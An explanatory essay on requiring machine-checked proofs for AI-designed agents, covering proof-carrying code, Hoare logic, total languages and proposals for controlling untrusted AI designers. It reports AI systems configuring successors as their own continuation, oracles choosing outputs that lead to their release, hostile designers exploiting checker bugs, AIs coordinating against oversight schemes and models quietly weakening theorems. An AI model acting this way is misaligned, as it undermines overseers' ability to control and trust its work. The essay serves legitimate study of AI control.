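# Requiring machine-checkable proofs with AI-designed agents

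## What it means for a design to arrive with a proof

Formal verification means proving that a program has a stated property, in a logic precise enough for a computer to check every step. Engineers have used it on compilers, operating system kernels and cryptographic code, mostly code that they or their colleagues wrote. A *proof requirement* applies this technique to work from an untrusted source. Suppose some people ask a capable AI system, the *designer*, to design an agent, which is a program that pursues a task on its own by doing things like buying goods, sending messages and running other software. They decide in advance which properties the agent must have, and the designer must supply a formal proof that its design has them. A machine checks the proof, and any design without one is rejected.

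### The untrusted designer

An early version of the idea appears in Paul Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010). Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagined people who have the code of a very capable AI that has no regard for human welfare, and who want it to design a friendly one. They run it under encryption that lets it compute without anyone outside being able to read the computation. An automatic arbiter then tests the AI's design and runs it if it passes. Otherwise, the people outside learn only that it failed. One commenter on the post thought the scheme's weak point was the test rather than the encryption.

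The test matters so much because an AI that can only answer questions, known as an oracle, still affects the world through its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) models such a system as a reward maximiser choosing among possible outputs, at least one of which eventually leads to its release. If release carries the highest reward, the system picks that output. An agent design is unusually well suited to this because the people who asked for it intend to run it.

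There is some evidence that an AI designer might favour designs that serve its own ends. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned five open-weight models on plain statements about what the word "I" refers to. None of the statements expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgment. The models were then asked to configure a more capable successor. The untuned models chose a successor that follows the operator in 96 percent of answers. Models that had learned to identify with their lineage, their goal or their preferences made the successor their own continuation in 43 to 48 percent of answers, while those that identified with their weights or their running process stayed close to the baseline. The models answered multiple-choice scenarios and built nothing, so this is weak evidence about how they would act. But the case for requiring a proof doesn't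 depend on finding bad intent, because the requirement should work even when nobody knows the designer's motives.

### Judging one proof instead of every program

The obvious alternative to requiring a proof, a program that reads any design and reports whether it will behave safely, is impossible for designs written in a general-purpose language. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide which programs in such a language have a given behavioural property, if some have it and others lack it. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI systems. The theorem covers only behaviour. A program can still decide whether another program's description has at most 100 states, as *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out. Real machines have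 finite memory, which removes the impossibility but leaves most of the difficulty. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that with bounds on context, values and running time, the safety of a language-model agent is decidable but PSPACE-complete, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

When a design arrives with a proof, the checker only has to check that proof about that program, not work out what an arbitrary program would do. But it rejects some safe designs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that runs through the even numbers greater than 2 and takes a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody had proved the conjecture when the paper was written, so nobody could have supplied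 a proof that the program was safe. Any sound system of checkable evidence leaves out infinitely many safe programs.

For people who want one working agent, that loss is smaller than it sounds. They need only one useful design that has a proof, rather than a verdict on every program, and the designer can look for it among programs that are easy to reason about. Melo and colleagues make a similar point: from a finite set of components with the desired property, and operations that preserve it, one can build an unlimited number of systems that provably have it. Pérez-Acle also ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a small test language, and sound methods could be used to determine whether each program was safe in 98.2 percent of cases. That figure is a poor guide to agents, though, because these were toy programs that nobody wrote to resist analysis.

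Requiring a proof still lets the AI choose among the designs that pass. When people only need to know whether a theorem holds, they can discard the proof and keep a single bit, as *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* (2022) suggests. With an agent, they have to take the design itself, including everything the stated properties do not mention. Christiano tried to remove this freedom in a second post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010). Its procedure asks a series of fresh AIs yes-or-no questions, under threat of destruction, until their replies spell out the shortest valid answer, with ties broken alphabetically, so that no AI gets to choose. The procedure depended on the AIs answering honestly out of self-interest. Readers objected that the AIs might coordinate instead, and Christiano added a note conceding that the scheme does not work.

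### Specification, model, proof, checker

Whoever sets a proof requirement has to write the *specification*, the formal statement of the property that the design must have. "The agent never overspends" is too vague to prove until someone decides what counts as spending and over what period. The theorem is about a *formal model*, which is a mathematical description of the program, the machine that runs it and, if the property mentions it, the outside world.

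A formal proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule of the logic. A *proof checker*, whose core programmers call the kernel, reads the list and accepts it only if every line obeys the rules. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) gives a complete twelve-line proof that any quotient and remainder returned by a routine for division by repeated subtraction are correct. Each line is printed with the axiom, lemma or earlier lines that justify it, so a reader could check the proof line by line without understanding why the routine works.

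This is why checking a proof takes much less work than finding one. The checker reads the proof once, so its work grows roughly in proportion to the proof's length. A blind search, as a commenter on Christiano's second post worked out, faces 2ⁿ candidates of length n bits. At 100 bits that is more than 10³⁰ candidates, though checking any one of them takes an instant. (The proportion is only rough for modern systems because a short line can require a long evaluation. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel of the proof language Lean, lists evaluating expressions among the kernel's core operations.) The checker also doesn't need to be larger for longer proofs. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, quotes the observation that a proof may fill several megabytes while the program that verifies it stays small. A designer far more capable than its users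 can therefore put all its ability into the search without the users having to trust any of that work.

Anyone who relies on a checked proof still depends on a *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) separates the question of whether an object is a derivation in the logic from the question of whether it proves the claimed theorem. A second, independent checker helps answer the first question but not the second. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes AI-written programs that come with proofs and pass through a verified compiler. Their trusted base includes the specification and the proof checker, but not the AI. The same essay warns that language models sometimes quietly weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove.

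How large the trusted base has to be is partly an engineering question. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003) describes a checker for proof-carrying code, which is machine code that comes with a proof of its own safety. The checker was made as small as possible while still being useful, to measure how much a sceptic would have to read. The base has to be larger when a proof may be meant to mislead. Lean's manual distinguishes such proofs from honest attempts, which may contain mistakes. For high-risk cases, including unaligned AI, it recommends a tool that builds the proof in a sandbox and compares the proved theorem with the user's own copy of the statement. The sandbox then becomes part of the trusted base.

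### A purchasing agent with a spending limit

The standard method for proofs about programs dates to a 1949 talk by Alan Turing. He proposed that the programmer attach definite assertions to a routine, which a checker could confirm one by one (Apt and Olderog, 2019, *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*). Robert Floyd made this fully formal for flowcharts in 1967, and Hoare adapted it to program text in 1969. In the modern notation, the *Hoare triple* {P} S {Q} means that if P is true before program S starts, then Q is true when S finishes.

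Take an agent that receives a series of offers and may spend at most B dollars. Its designer submits this loop, with all amounts in whole dollars:

```
spent := 0
while offers remain do
    p := price of the next offer
    if spent + p ≤ B then
        buy the item
        spent := spent + p
```

The specification is the triple {B ≥ 0} *loop* {spent ≤ B}. There are infinitely many possible lists of offers, so nobody can prove it by trying them all. The proof uses an *invariant*, a statement that is true each time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is "spent is at most B". A tool can compute three formulas from the program, called the *verification conditions*, and if all three are true, the triple holds. The numerical examples use B = 100.

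1. The invariant holds at the start. The program sets spent to 0, so the formula is: if B ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ B. With the numbers, 0 ≤ 100.
2. Each pass preserves it. Hoare's rule for assignment works backwards: for "spent ≤ B" to be true after spent := spent + p, the formula "spent + p ≤ B" must be true before. The test in the loop has just established exactly that. If spent is 75 and the next price is 20, the new total is 95. If the price is 30, the sum would be 105, the test fails, and spent stays at 75.
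3. It implies the property. When no offers remain, the invariant gives spent ≤ B, and this is the property itself.

Given offers of 40, 35, 30 and 20 dollars, the agent buys the first two, skips the third and buys the last, spending 95 dollars in total. That run tests only one list, while the three conditions cover lists of any length and any limit of zero or more.

If the designer replaces the test "spent + p ≤ B" with "spent < B", the loop still spends exactly 100 on offers of 40, 35 and 25 when B is 100, so a tester who tries only that list won't find the fault. The second condition now requires that spent + p be at most B whenever spent is below B. This is false when spent is 75 and p is 30, because the total is 105. A sound logic has no proof of a false formula, so the design fails the check whether the fault was accidental or deliberate.

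In this example the invariant was the property itself, but usually somebody has to find a different one. *Not All Invariants Are Equal* (2026) works through a loop that starts with x = 0 and y = 100 and, as long as y is positive, adds 3 to x and subtracts 5 from y. The property to prove is that x exceeds y when the loop ends. "x > y" can't be the invariant because it is false at the start, but the equation 5x + 3y = 300 works. It holds at the start, each pass adds 15 to the left side and subtracts 15 from it, and once y is zero or less, x must be at least 60. Finding that equation takes some insight, while confirming it takes three lines of arithmetic. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) notes that no algorithm finds an adequate invariant for every program and property, and a proof requirement leaves the work of finding one to the designer.

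The triple describes only what is true if the loop finishes, so an agent that never finishes satisfies it. Hoare acknowledged this gap, and total languages close it by accepting no program that hangs. An agent that never buys anything also satisfies the triple, but that is a fault in the specification rather than the proof.

The formal model can also fail to match the machine. The proof above assumes ordinary whole numbers. Hoare observed that computers handle sums too large to store in several ways, and that a proof holds only on a machine that fits its axioms. Suppose the machine stores amounts in eight bits, so that 255 + 1 comes out as 0. If B is 200, spent is 150 and the price is 120, the true sum is 270 but the stored sum is 14. The test passes, and the agent has then spent 270 dollars in total while the variable spent reads 14. The proof remains valid for whole numbers. If the designer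 had written the test as p ≤ B − spent, the agent would have compared 120 with 50 and declined, but anyone would have to notice the difference only if the model included the machine's arithmetic.

### Where the views part

The purchasing agent is uncontroversial, but people disagree about what a proof requirement is worth when the program is itself a capable AI and the property is something like "does no serious harm". There are four main views. The first is that people should accept any design whose proof passes the checker, whoever or whatever produced it. The second is that they should accept only designs built from the start to be provable. The third is that they should leave the agent itself unproved and verify the *containment layer*, the conventional software that every one of its actions must pass through. The fourth is that proofs miss the dangers that matter. Supporters of these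 views disagree about how much work proofs take now that AI systems can write them, whether a proof checker can withstand a designer that is looking for its bugs, whether the theorem proved is the property anyone wanted, and how much anyone can prove about an agent whose behaviour comes from training rather than from a six-line loop.

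## The case for accepting any design whose proof checks

A proof checker is *sound* if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. The case for accepting any design with a checked proof rests on this definition, which applies to every text anyone could submit, whatever the author's motives or abilities. Even a hostile AI far smarter than its users could not get a sound checker to accept a proof of a false statement, because its intelligence would only help it find proofs that exist.

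The usual alternative is to trust a program because of where it came from, for example by checking a digital signature. But *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) points out that anyone can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) adds that even trusted people and the compilers they write can be error-prone or malicious. A signature on an untrusted AI's design would show only that the AI produced it.

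### How proof-carrying code works

George Necula and Peter Lee, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, developed proof-carrying code to address a problem in operating systems. The kernel can read and write all of the machine's memory. Some applications run much faster if the kernel executes part of their code inside itself, but a fault in that code could corrupt the whole system. With proof-carrying code, the application (the *producer*) sends its machine code with a proof, and the kernel (the *consumer*) checks the proof before running the code. For AI-designed agents, the designer is the producer and the people who asked for the design are the consumer.

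The consumer first publishes a safety policy, which has three parts. The first is the verification-condition generator, a program that computes a verification condition for any submitted code. The second is the list of axioms and rules that a proof may use. The third is a precondition, which describes the state of the machine when the kernel calls the code.

Necula and Lee illustrate this with a kernel that keeps a table of entries, one for each user process. An entry has two eight-byte words, a tag and a data word. The user's code receives the address of its own entry in a register called r0. It may read both words, but it may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. So the precondition is:

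- the addresses r0 and r0 + 8 are readable;
- if the tag is not zero, r0 + 8 is writable.

The submitted program loads the data word and the tag, adds one to the data, and stores the result where this is allowed. If the tag is zero, a branch skips the store. The generator works backwards from the last instruction. For each load it adds the condition that the address is readable, for each store it adds the condition that the address is writable, and at each branch it splits the formula into two cases. For this program, the verification condition is that in every state satisfying the precondition, both words are readable and, if the tag is not zero, the data word is writable. The proof is short because the precondition already includes these facts.

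Suppose a hostile producer leaves out the instruction that skips the store. The formula then requires the data word to be writable for every tag. The precondition guarantees this only for nonzero tags, so the formula is false and no proof exists.

The policy also deals with the problem that let the purchasing agent overspend, a proof that assumed ordinary whole numbers instead of the machine's arithmetic. Necula and Lee's program finds the tag's address by adding 8 to r0 and later subtracting 8. This always gives back r0 in ordinary arithmetic, but in 64-bit machine arithmetic it does so only if r0 started with a valid 64-bit value. Their rule for that step therefore requires a proof that r0 did, which the full precondition supplies.

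The producer has to write the proof in a form that a machine can check. Necula and Lee chose the Edinburgh Logical Framework (LF), a small language for describing logics. In LF, every statement corresponds to a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. Checking a proof is therefore type checking, the same kind of routine test a compiler uses to reject code that adds a number to a list. Their type checker took about five pages of C, and they remarked that a programmer who distrusted it could easily write another.

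Necula's paper connects this test to safety with two theorems, both of which he proved by hand. The adequacy theorem shows that an expression of the right type always corresponds to a real derivation in the logic. The soundness theorem shows that if the verification condition has a derivation and the precondition is true at the start, the program reads only valid memory and, if it finishes, ends in a state the policy allows.

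When the package arrives, the kernel extracts the machine code, computes the verification condition itself rather than relying on the producer to state it, and checks that the enclosed proof proves that condition. If the check succeeds, the kernel can run the code any number of times without further checks.

The same procedure protects against tampering. If someone alters the code on its way to the consumer, the verification condition will almost certainly change, and the old proof won't fit it. An altered proof is either invalid or a proof of something else. Some code changes, such as reordering instructions, may leave the condition unchanged, in which case the altered code passes the check and is still safe. If an attacker replaces both the code and the proof and the check succeeds, the new code is also safe because it has its own valid proof. The attacker is then in the same position as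 any other producer, and consumers don't need to trust producers. Necula calls proof-carrying code "intrinsically safe" for this reason.

### The packet filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, short routines that the kernel runs on every incoming network packet to decide whether to pass it to an application. Under their policy, a filter could read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and could write only to the scratch area. All branches had to go forwards, which ruled out loops and guaranteed that the filter would finish. They wrote four filters by hand in DEC Alpha assembly language, using optimisations that would have been hard for a compiler to find. A simple theorem prover then produced each proof in about 5 to 10 seconds when it needed no help.

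| Filter | Packets it accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| 2 | IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| 3 | IP or ARP packets exchanged between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| 4 | TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as long as the code. Necula and Lee timed the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy network at their university, and compared them with three other ways of running untrusted code safely. The standard one, the BSD Packet Filter (BPF), interprets a filter and checks its memory accesses as it runs, and was about ten times slower. Software fault isolation inserts extra instructions that keep memory accesses within bounds. The proof-carrying filters ran about 25 percent faster than the fault-isolation versions, even though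 the latter followed a looser rule about what they could read. The third approach was to write the filters in the safe part of the language Modula-3 and trust the compiler. Necula wrote in a later summary that the proof-carrying filters were twice as fast as the Modula-3 ones.

The other methods take less time at the start because they require no proof checking. Filter 4 made up for its checking time after 1,200 packets compared with BPF, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with fault isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets took less than half a minute.

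The experiment is good evidence that checking a proof can be fast, but weaker evidence about how hard it is to find one. The filters were tiny, the property was memory safety, and the people who wrote the policy also wrote the programs. Necula and Lee also certified a 39-instruction checksum routine that ran twice as fast as the operating system's own version. Checking its proof took only 3.6 milliseconds, but the proof was harder to produce because the routine contained a loop, and they had to write the loop invariant by hand. They called finding invariants the most important problem still to solve.

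A producer who gets stuck can also change the program. If it's hard to prove that an array access stays within bounds, the producer can insert a test just before the access, and then the proof is easy. The program runs slightly slower but is just as safe for the consumer.

### Moving the typing rules out of the trusted base

The consumer still has to trust the policy, which was large in the early systems. Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, listed the parts that had to be free of bugs: the verification-condition generator, the logical axioms, the typing rules and the proof checker. In one commercial system the generator alone was 23,000 lines of C. A bug in the generator makes the producer prove the wrong formula, and the consumer then checks the proof against that same formula. Necula also admitted to choosing the axioms for arithmetic "a bit haphazardly" and extending them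 as needed.

Typing rules are statements such as "if x points to a pair of integers, then the words at addresses x and x + 1 are readable, and each holds an integer". They make it possible to generate proofs automatically for large programs, because a compiler already tracks the types of the values it handles. Necula had argued for these rules on paper, but the checker in his system accepted them as axioms.

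Appel and Felty (2000), in *A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code*, removed them from the policy. They started from higher-order logic with arithmetic, which is enough to build most of modern mathematics, and defined each type as a property of a memory and an address. For pairs, the definition amounts to this:

*v points to a pair of types A and B in memory m* means that v and v + 1 are readable, the word at v has type A in m, and the word at v + 1 has type B in m.

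Anyone can prove the typing rule for pairs as a lemma by unpacking this definition. The producer sends such lemmas with their proofs, and the checker examines them like everything else. Appel and Felty also got rid of the verification-condition generator. Their policy defines each machine instruction as a relation between the state of the registers and memory before it runs and their state afterwards. This relation includes no resulting state for a load from an unreadable address, so a program is safe if it can never reach a state with no next step.

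Appel and Felty observed that only bugs on the consumer's side can compromise safety. This matters most when the producer is hostile. For example, when a program writes a word to memory, their theorem preserves the typing statement for a pair at addresses v and v + 1 only if the write went to neither address. Suppose an older policy had included this rule as an axiom but omitted those two conditions. An honest compiler might never produce a program in which the omission mattered. A hostile producer would look for that case, overwrite half of a pair with an address of its choosing, and then use the faulty axiom to "prove" that the pair was intact. The foundational version prevents this because it requires a proof of the rule, and the rule can't be proved without the two conditions.

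The trusted base also shrank a great deal, to fewer than 2,700 lines of code in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*. By comparison, *JVM TCB* (Appel and Wang, 2002) found that users of several Java virtual machines had to trust between 36,000 and 229,000 lines to run untrusted programs safely.

All of this makes the proofs more complicated, which Appel and Felty considered the right trade-off. The work was slow for people. According to Princeton University's project page, *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, the research began in 1999 and the group had assembled all the pieces by 2005. The first version couldn't handle data that a program changes after creating it. But if the producer is a very capable AI, the extra work falls on the party best able to do it.

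### Proof-carrying code today

Linux users can load small programs into the kernel through eBPF, the successor to BPF. The kernel analyses each program before accepting it, but the analysis is crude and rejects some safe ones. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes some data into an 800-byte buffer and then writes more data into whatever space is left. The total can never exceed 800 bytes. But the kernel tracks the starting point and the length of the second write separately, finds that each could be as large as 800, and rejects the program because the sum might be 1,600. A 33-step proof of 852 bytes establishes that the start and the length always add up to 800.

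The Linux patch proposal *bpf* (2025) provides a way to use such proofs. When the kernel's own analysis gets stuck, the kernel writes down the condition it needs and sends it to an ordinary program outside the kernel. That program does the hard search and returns a proof, and the kernel only checks it. This is the arrangement of 1996 again, except that the producer proves only what the kernel couldn't work out for itself. (Cai and colleagues built Keel, a checker with its own proof of soundness, after finding bugs in an earlier one.)

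Some researchers already accept AI-written work on this basis. For *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents, mostly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs. A human set the goals and reviewed the specifications. No human reviewed the code or proofs, and the researchers accepted them only because a proof assistant or verified checker did.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

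Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, extend the idea from kernels to society as a whole. Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro is a researcher who has written on AI safety for many years. They want people to treat advanced AI as an adversary, whether it acts for itself or for a malicious user, and to rely only on guarantees that an adversary can't get around. Their plan has five components:

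- A *provably compliant system* is hardware, software, a social arrangement or some mixture of these that provably meets a formal specification.
- *Proof-carrying code* is software that contains a proof of its own compliance.
- *Provably compliant hardware* is physical equipment that operates only under a provable contract.
- A *provable contract* is a set of rules that secure hardware checks before a physical action takes place, such as a drone taking off.
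- A *provable meta-contract* restricts how people create or change other contracts, for instance by fixing a voting procedure for updates.

Proof requirements can be applied in layers. A graphics processor built as provably compliant hardware would run only code that comes with a proof that it meets the processor's specification. Tegmark and Omohundro apply this to a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus with drones. The biochemical design system would produce only designs with a safety proof, the processors would run only certified programs, and the DNA synthesiser and drones would also require proofs before operating. They compare the scheme to drug approval, where a company has to convince a regulator before it can sell a product, but the hardware would enforce this rule automatically. (Proofs for single actions belong with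 the case for verifying the software around an agent.)

Under the proposal, AI can discover the algorithms for each program, write the code, and prove that the code meets the specification. Humans write the specification, with AI helping them notice properties they have left out. The rule, in Tegmark and Omohundro's words, is that "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker."

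Tegmark and Omohundro consider this division workable because the checker can be so small. Their example is Metamath, a system for writing formal mathematics, which has a verifier of about 300 lines of Python (Omohundro has elsewhere said 350). Omohundro notes that it can check all of Metamath's roughly 40,000 theorems in a few seconds. He argues that once people have made sure this short program is correct, they can let untrusted AIs do much of the work. Tegmark and Omohundro also respond to the objection that nobody could understand a proof about something as complicated as a language model. They say people need to understand only the specification and the checker, not the proof.

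They go further and argue that proof is the *only* way to keep control of very capable AI. They appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, they argue, if a safety property has no proof, some sequence of events can violate it, and a capable enough adversary may find that sequence. The reasoning is easy to follow for a single machine with a complete formal model. Either some state the machine can reach violates the property, or a list of all the reachable states amounts to a proof, though perhaps one far too long for anyone to write down. Testing can't replace a proof, in their view, because passing a test shows only that the testers found no problem.

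### An oracle that outputs only proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, described a far stricter use of proofs, the *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI may produce only a proof of it in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics. The proof goes to a verifier that outputs a 0 or a 1, and thermite then destroys the verifier.

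Yudkowsky reached this design through an imagined conversation about an AI that only answers questions. One speaker keeps adding restrictions, first sealing the AI in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, then running it inside several layers of simulation, and finally letting it send only a few bits to indicate which of two policies is better. The other finds a problem each time. Even a few bits of advice are dangerous if the AI can choose them to steer people towards a future it prefers. A checked theorem avoids this problem because it is true whatever the AI wanted. The AI can still decide whether to supply a proof, so a 0 doesn't mean that the theorem is false, but a 1 can be trusted.

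The sceptical speaker concedes that this might work, but complains that it's useless for making the world safer. Researchers seldom know which theorem they need, because most of their work is thinking of the right statement. With such an oracle, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but the speaker's own field, AI alignment theory, would have gained perhaps a week or a month.

The natural remedy is to let the AI suggest theorems too, for example by outlining an agent and proving something about it. The sceptic's worry then returns in full, because the AI again chooses much of what people receive, as it does under a proof requirement for agent designs. Supporters of that requirement can point out that Necula and Lee's kernel also accepted whole programs rather than single bits. This was safe because the policy covered every memory access a filter could make. Whether accepting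 an agent is equally safe depends on how much of its possible behaviour the specification covers.

### What the argument assumes

Necula wrote that a consumer of proof-carrying code must trust the checker's implementation and the soundness of the safety policy. Both assumptions are stronger when a capable AI designs the agent. Neither the checker nor the computer it runs on may have a bug that the designer could find and exploit. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want proof-checking hardware to erase its cryptographic keys if it detects tampering.

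The formal model has to include everything that affects the property. Necula and Lee deliberately left the processor's pipeline, cache, timing and interrupts out of theirs, because memory safety didn't depend on them and a complete description would have been hard to trust. For an agent that acts in the world, somebody has to decide which details the model can safely leave out.

The specification has to cover every harm that people care about, but Tegmark and Omohundro don't claim that anyone can yet formalise "don't harm humans". They propose starting with properties that are easy to write down, for example that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, and they expect large gains in safety from those alone.

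Useful agents with proofs also have to exist, and the designer has to be able to find them. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful proof-carrying programs will mostly not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. They hope that AI will extract what a trained network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code without losing much performance.

Finally, people have to refuse designs that come without proofs, even when those designs look better or are ready sooner. A kernel automatically rejects such designs on its own machine. For AI in general, Tegmark and Omohundro call for a worldwide industry standard under which powerful hardware runs only designs that come with proofs.

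## The case for accepting only designs built to be proved

Steve Omohundro argues that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because people can design their systems so that proofs about them are possible. He is replying to critics of formal verification, who often cite the halting problem, Turing's result that no program can decide for every program whether it will finish. Some supporters of proof requirements turn his reply into a rule that the designer may use only languages and methods that make proofs easy, and people refuse anything written another way.

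The rule is meant to ensure that the designer can find a proof for a useful agent. A sound checker already rejects false proofs without it. Tegmark and Omohundro also want AI to write verified systems quickly and on a large scale, and they note that creating the code and the proof together often works better than writing the code first and then looking for a proof.

### Languages in which every program finishes

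In most programming languages, an expression that should produce a whole number may crash or run forever instead. David Turner's *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (1995) points out that nobody can assume even that e − e = 0 in such a language, because the computation of e may never end. Turner, a computer scientist at the University of Kent, proposed a language in which every program the compiler accepts finishes with a result, so that the ordinary rules of mathematics apply. Programmers now call this a *total language*, after Turner's later paper *Total Functional Programming* (2004).

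Turner's language has three restrictions:

- Every built-in operation must return a result for every input. Even 0/0 needs an answer, and Turner suggests 0.
- A data type may not contain functions that take the same type as input, because a program could use them to loop without ever calling itself by name.
- A function that calls itself must pass on a piece of the input it received, such as a list without its first element. A finite input has only so many pieces, so the calls must come to an end. This is *structural recursion*.

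Turner illustrates the last rule with a fast way to compute xⁿ, which squares x and halves n (rounding down) at each step:

```
pow x n = 1                          if n = 0
        = x * pow (x * x) (n / 2)    if n is odd
        = pow (x * x) (n / 2)        otherwise
```

This program always finishes, but the compiler rejects it. Turner's language builds whole numbers by repeatedly adding one, so n − 1 counts as a piece of n, while n/2 does not. The compiler accepts a version that first turns n into a list of its binary digits, lowest digit first:

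```
pow x n           = pow1 x (bits n)
pow1 x []         = 1
pow1 x (1 : rest) = x * pow1 (x * x) rest
pow1 x (0 : rest) = pow1 (x * x) rest
```

To compute 3⁵, the program turns 5 into the list of binary digits 1, 0, 1. For the first digit, 1, it keeps 3 as a factor and squares 3 to get 9. For the second, 0, it only squares 9 to get 81. For the last, 1, it keeps 81 as a factor, and the result is 3 × 81 = 243. The rejected program multiplies the same numbers.

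A compiler can check structural recursion without help from the programmer. Abel and Altenkirch's *A Predicative Analysis of Structural Recursion* presents a small program called foetus that does this. Such checks look only at the form of the code, so they reject some harmless functions. McBride's *Turing-Completeness Totally Free* gives an example that the proof language Agda rejects: f(0) = 0 and f(n + 1) = f(f(n)) + 1. The function returns its input, but the outer call receives f(n) rather than n, and nobody can tell that f(n) is smaller than n + 1 without first working out what f does.

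A more flexible rule uses a *decreasing measure*. The programmer names a quantity that can't fall forever and proves that it falls with every call. The first version of pow passes this test with n as the measure, because half of n, rounded down, is less than n whenever n is above zero. Turner left such proofs out to keep the language simple enough for first-year students. That reason doesn't apply to an AI designer, which has to supply proofs anyway.

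Turner estimated that about 80 percent of the algorithms people ordinarily write already use structural recursion, and conjectured that programmers could rewrite the rest without making them slower. Quicksort, for example, is not structurally recursive, but a structurally recursive tree-based sort makes exactly the same comparisons. Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor was harder to express naturally in this form. The estimate comes from one person's experience with textbook algorithms, so it is weak evidence about agents.

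Many agents are meant to run indefinitely, waiting for messages. Turner treats such a program as a function that turns an endless stream of requests into an endless stream of responses. The program must be *productive*, meaning that it produces some output before each call to itself. In Telford and Turner's *Ensuring Termination in ESFP*, the compiler enforces this rule along with the one for finite data. The purchasing agent is productive if it answers "buy" or "decline" to each offer before it reads the next. The compiler rejects an agent that stays silent until a cheap enough offer arrives, since that offer may never come. Turner ran into the same difficulty with a program that lists the prime numbers. The compiler would accept it only after the programmer added a limit on how far away the next prime could be.

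### The evaluator that a total language lacks

An *evaluator* is a program that takes another program's code and an input, and returns the result of running that code on the input. An agent needs one to run code that it writes or receives. A total language can't contain its own evaluator.

Suppose every program in the language has a number, and the language contains an evaluator u, so that u(p, x) is the result of running program p on input x. Then the language also contains the program d(x) = u(x, x) + 1. If this program's number is c, running it on its own number gives d(c) = u(c, c) + 1. But u(c, c) is the result of running program c on input c, which is d(c). So d(c) = d(c) + 1, which no number satisfies. An ordinary language avoids the contradiction because d(c) runs forever.

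Turner didn't consider this a serious loss. Programmers can write the evaluator in a stronger total language, whose own evaluator needs a still stronger language. They can also write a total language's compiler in that same language, because a compiler only translates programs and doesn't run them.

The proof assumes that the code of a program is plain data, such as a number. Brown and Palsberg (2016), in *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, avoided this assumption in F-omega, a total language that many researchers had believed could not interpret itself. In their system, the type of a coded program depends on the type of the program it encodes, so the type checker can exclude the step u(x, x), which uses x both as the code of a function and as that function's input. Without that step, the proof no longer rules out a self-interpreter, and Brown and Palsberg built one.

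Other researchers questioned how much this changes. Andrej Bauer's *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (2016) showed that practically any total language with numbers and pairs has a self-interpreter under Brown and Palsberg's definition, and concluded that the definition needed improving. *The Normalization Barrier Revisited* (Ding and Zhang, 2024) found that the original impossibility returns if the interpreter receives programs as plain data, checks their types itself and reports an error when a program is badly typed. An agent that receives code from outside is in this position, because the code arrives as text.

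Limiting the number of steps is an easy way around the problem. McBride shows that a total language can run any recursive program, even a simulation of an arbitrary Turing machine, if the caller supplies some "petrol" and each recursive call uses one unit of it. If the petrol runs out before the program finishes, it stops without an answer.

But totality guarantees only that an agent eventually finishes. Any agent becomes total if it counts down its steps from 10³⁰ and stops at zero, and it can do a great deal of harm before then. It also may not produce an answer in a useful time. A design therefore needs a proof about what it does as well as a proof that it finishes.

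### Types and contracts that carry the specification

In Agda, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), as in the logical framework that Necula and Lee used, a program of the right type counts as a proof. This is the main reason these languages need totality. A function that only calls itself could have any type, so it would count as a proof of every statement, including false ones.

In these languages, a type can also mention particular values. Programmers call this a *dependent type*, and it lets the type of an agent include its specification. In Lean, the people who want a purchasing agent could give the designer this line:

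```
def buy (B : Nat) (offers : List Nat) :
    {bought : List Nat // bought.sum ≤ B}
```

The part in braces means "a list of prices, together with a proof that their sum is at most B". The designer has to write a function of this type, and the type checker rejects any function that comes without the proof. F*, a language from Microsoft Research and Inria, lets programmers attach the same condition to the type of the list, and an automatic solver tries to prove the formulas that result. Dafny instead uses a *contract*, which is a modern form of the Hoare triple:

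```
method Buy(B: nat, offers: seq<nat>) returns (bought: seq<nat>)
    ensures Sum(bought) <= B
```

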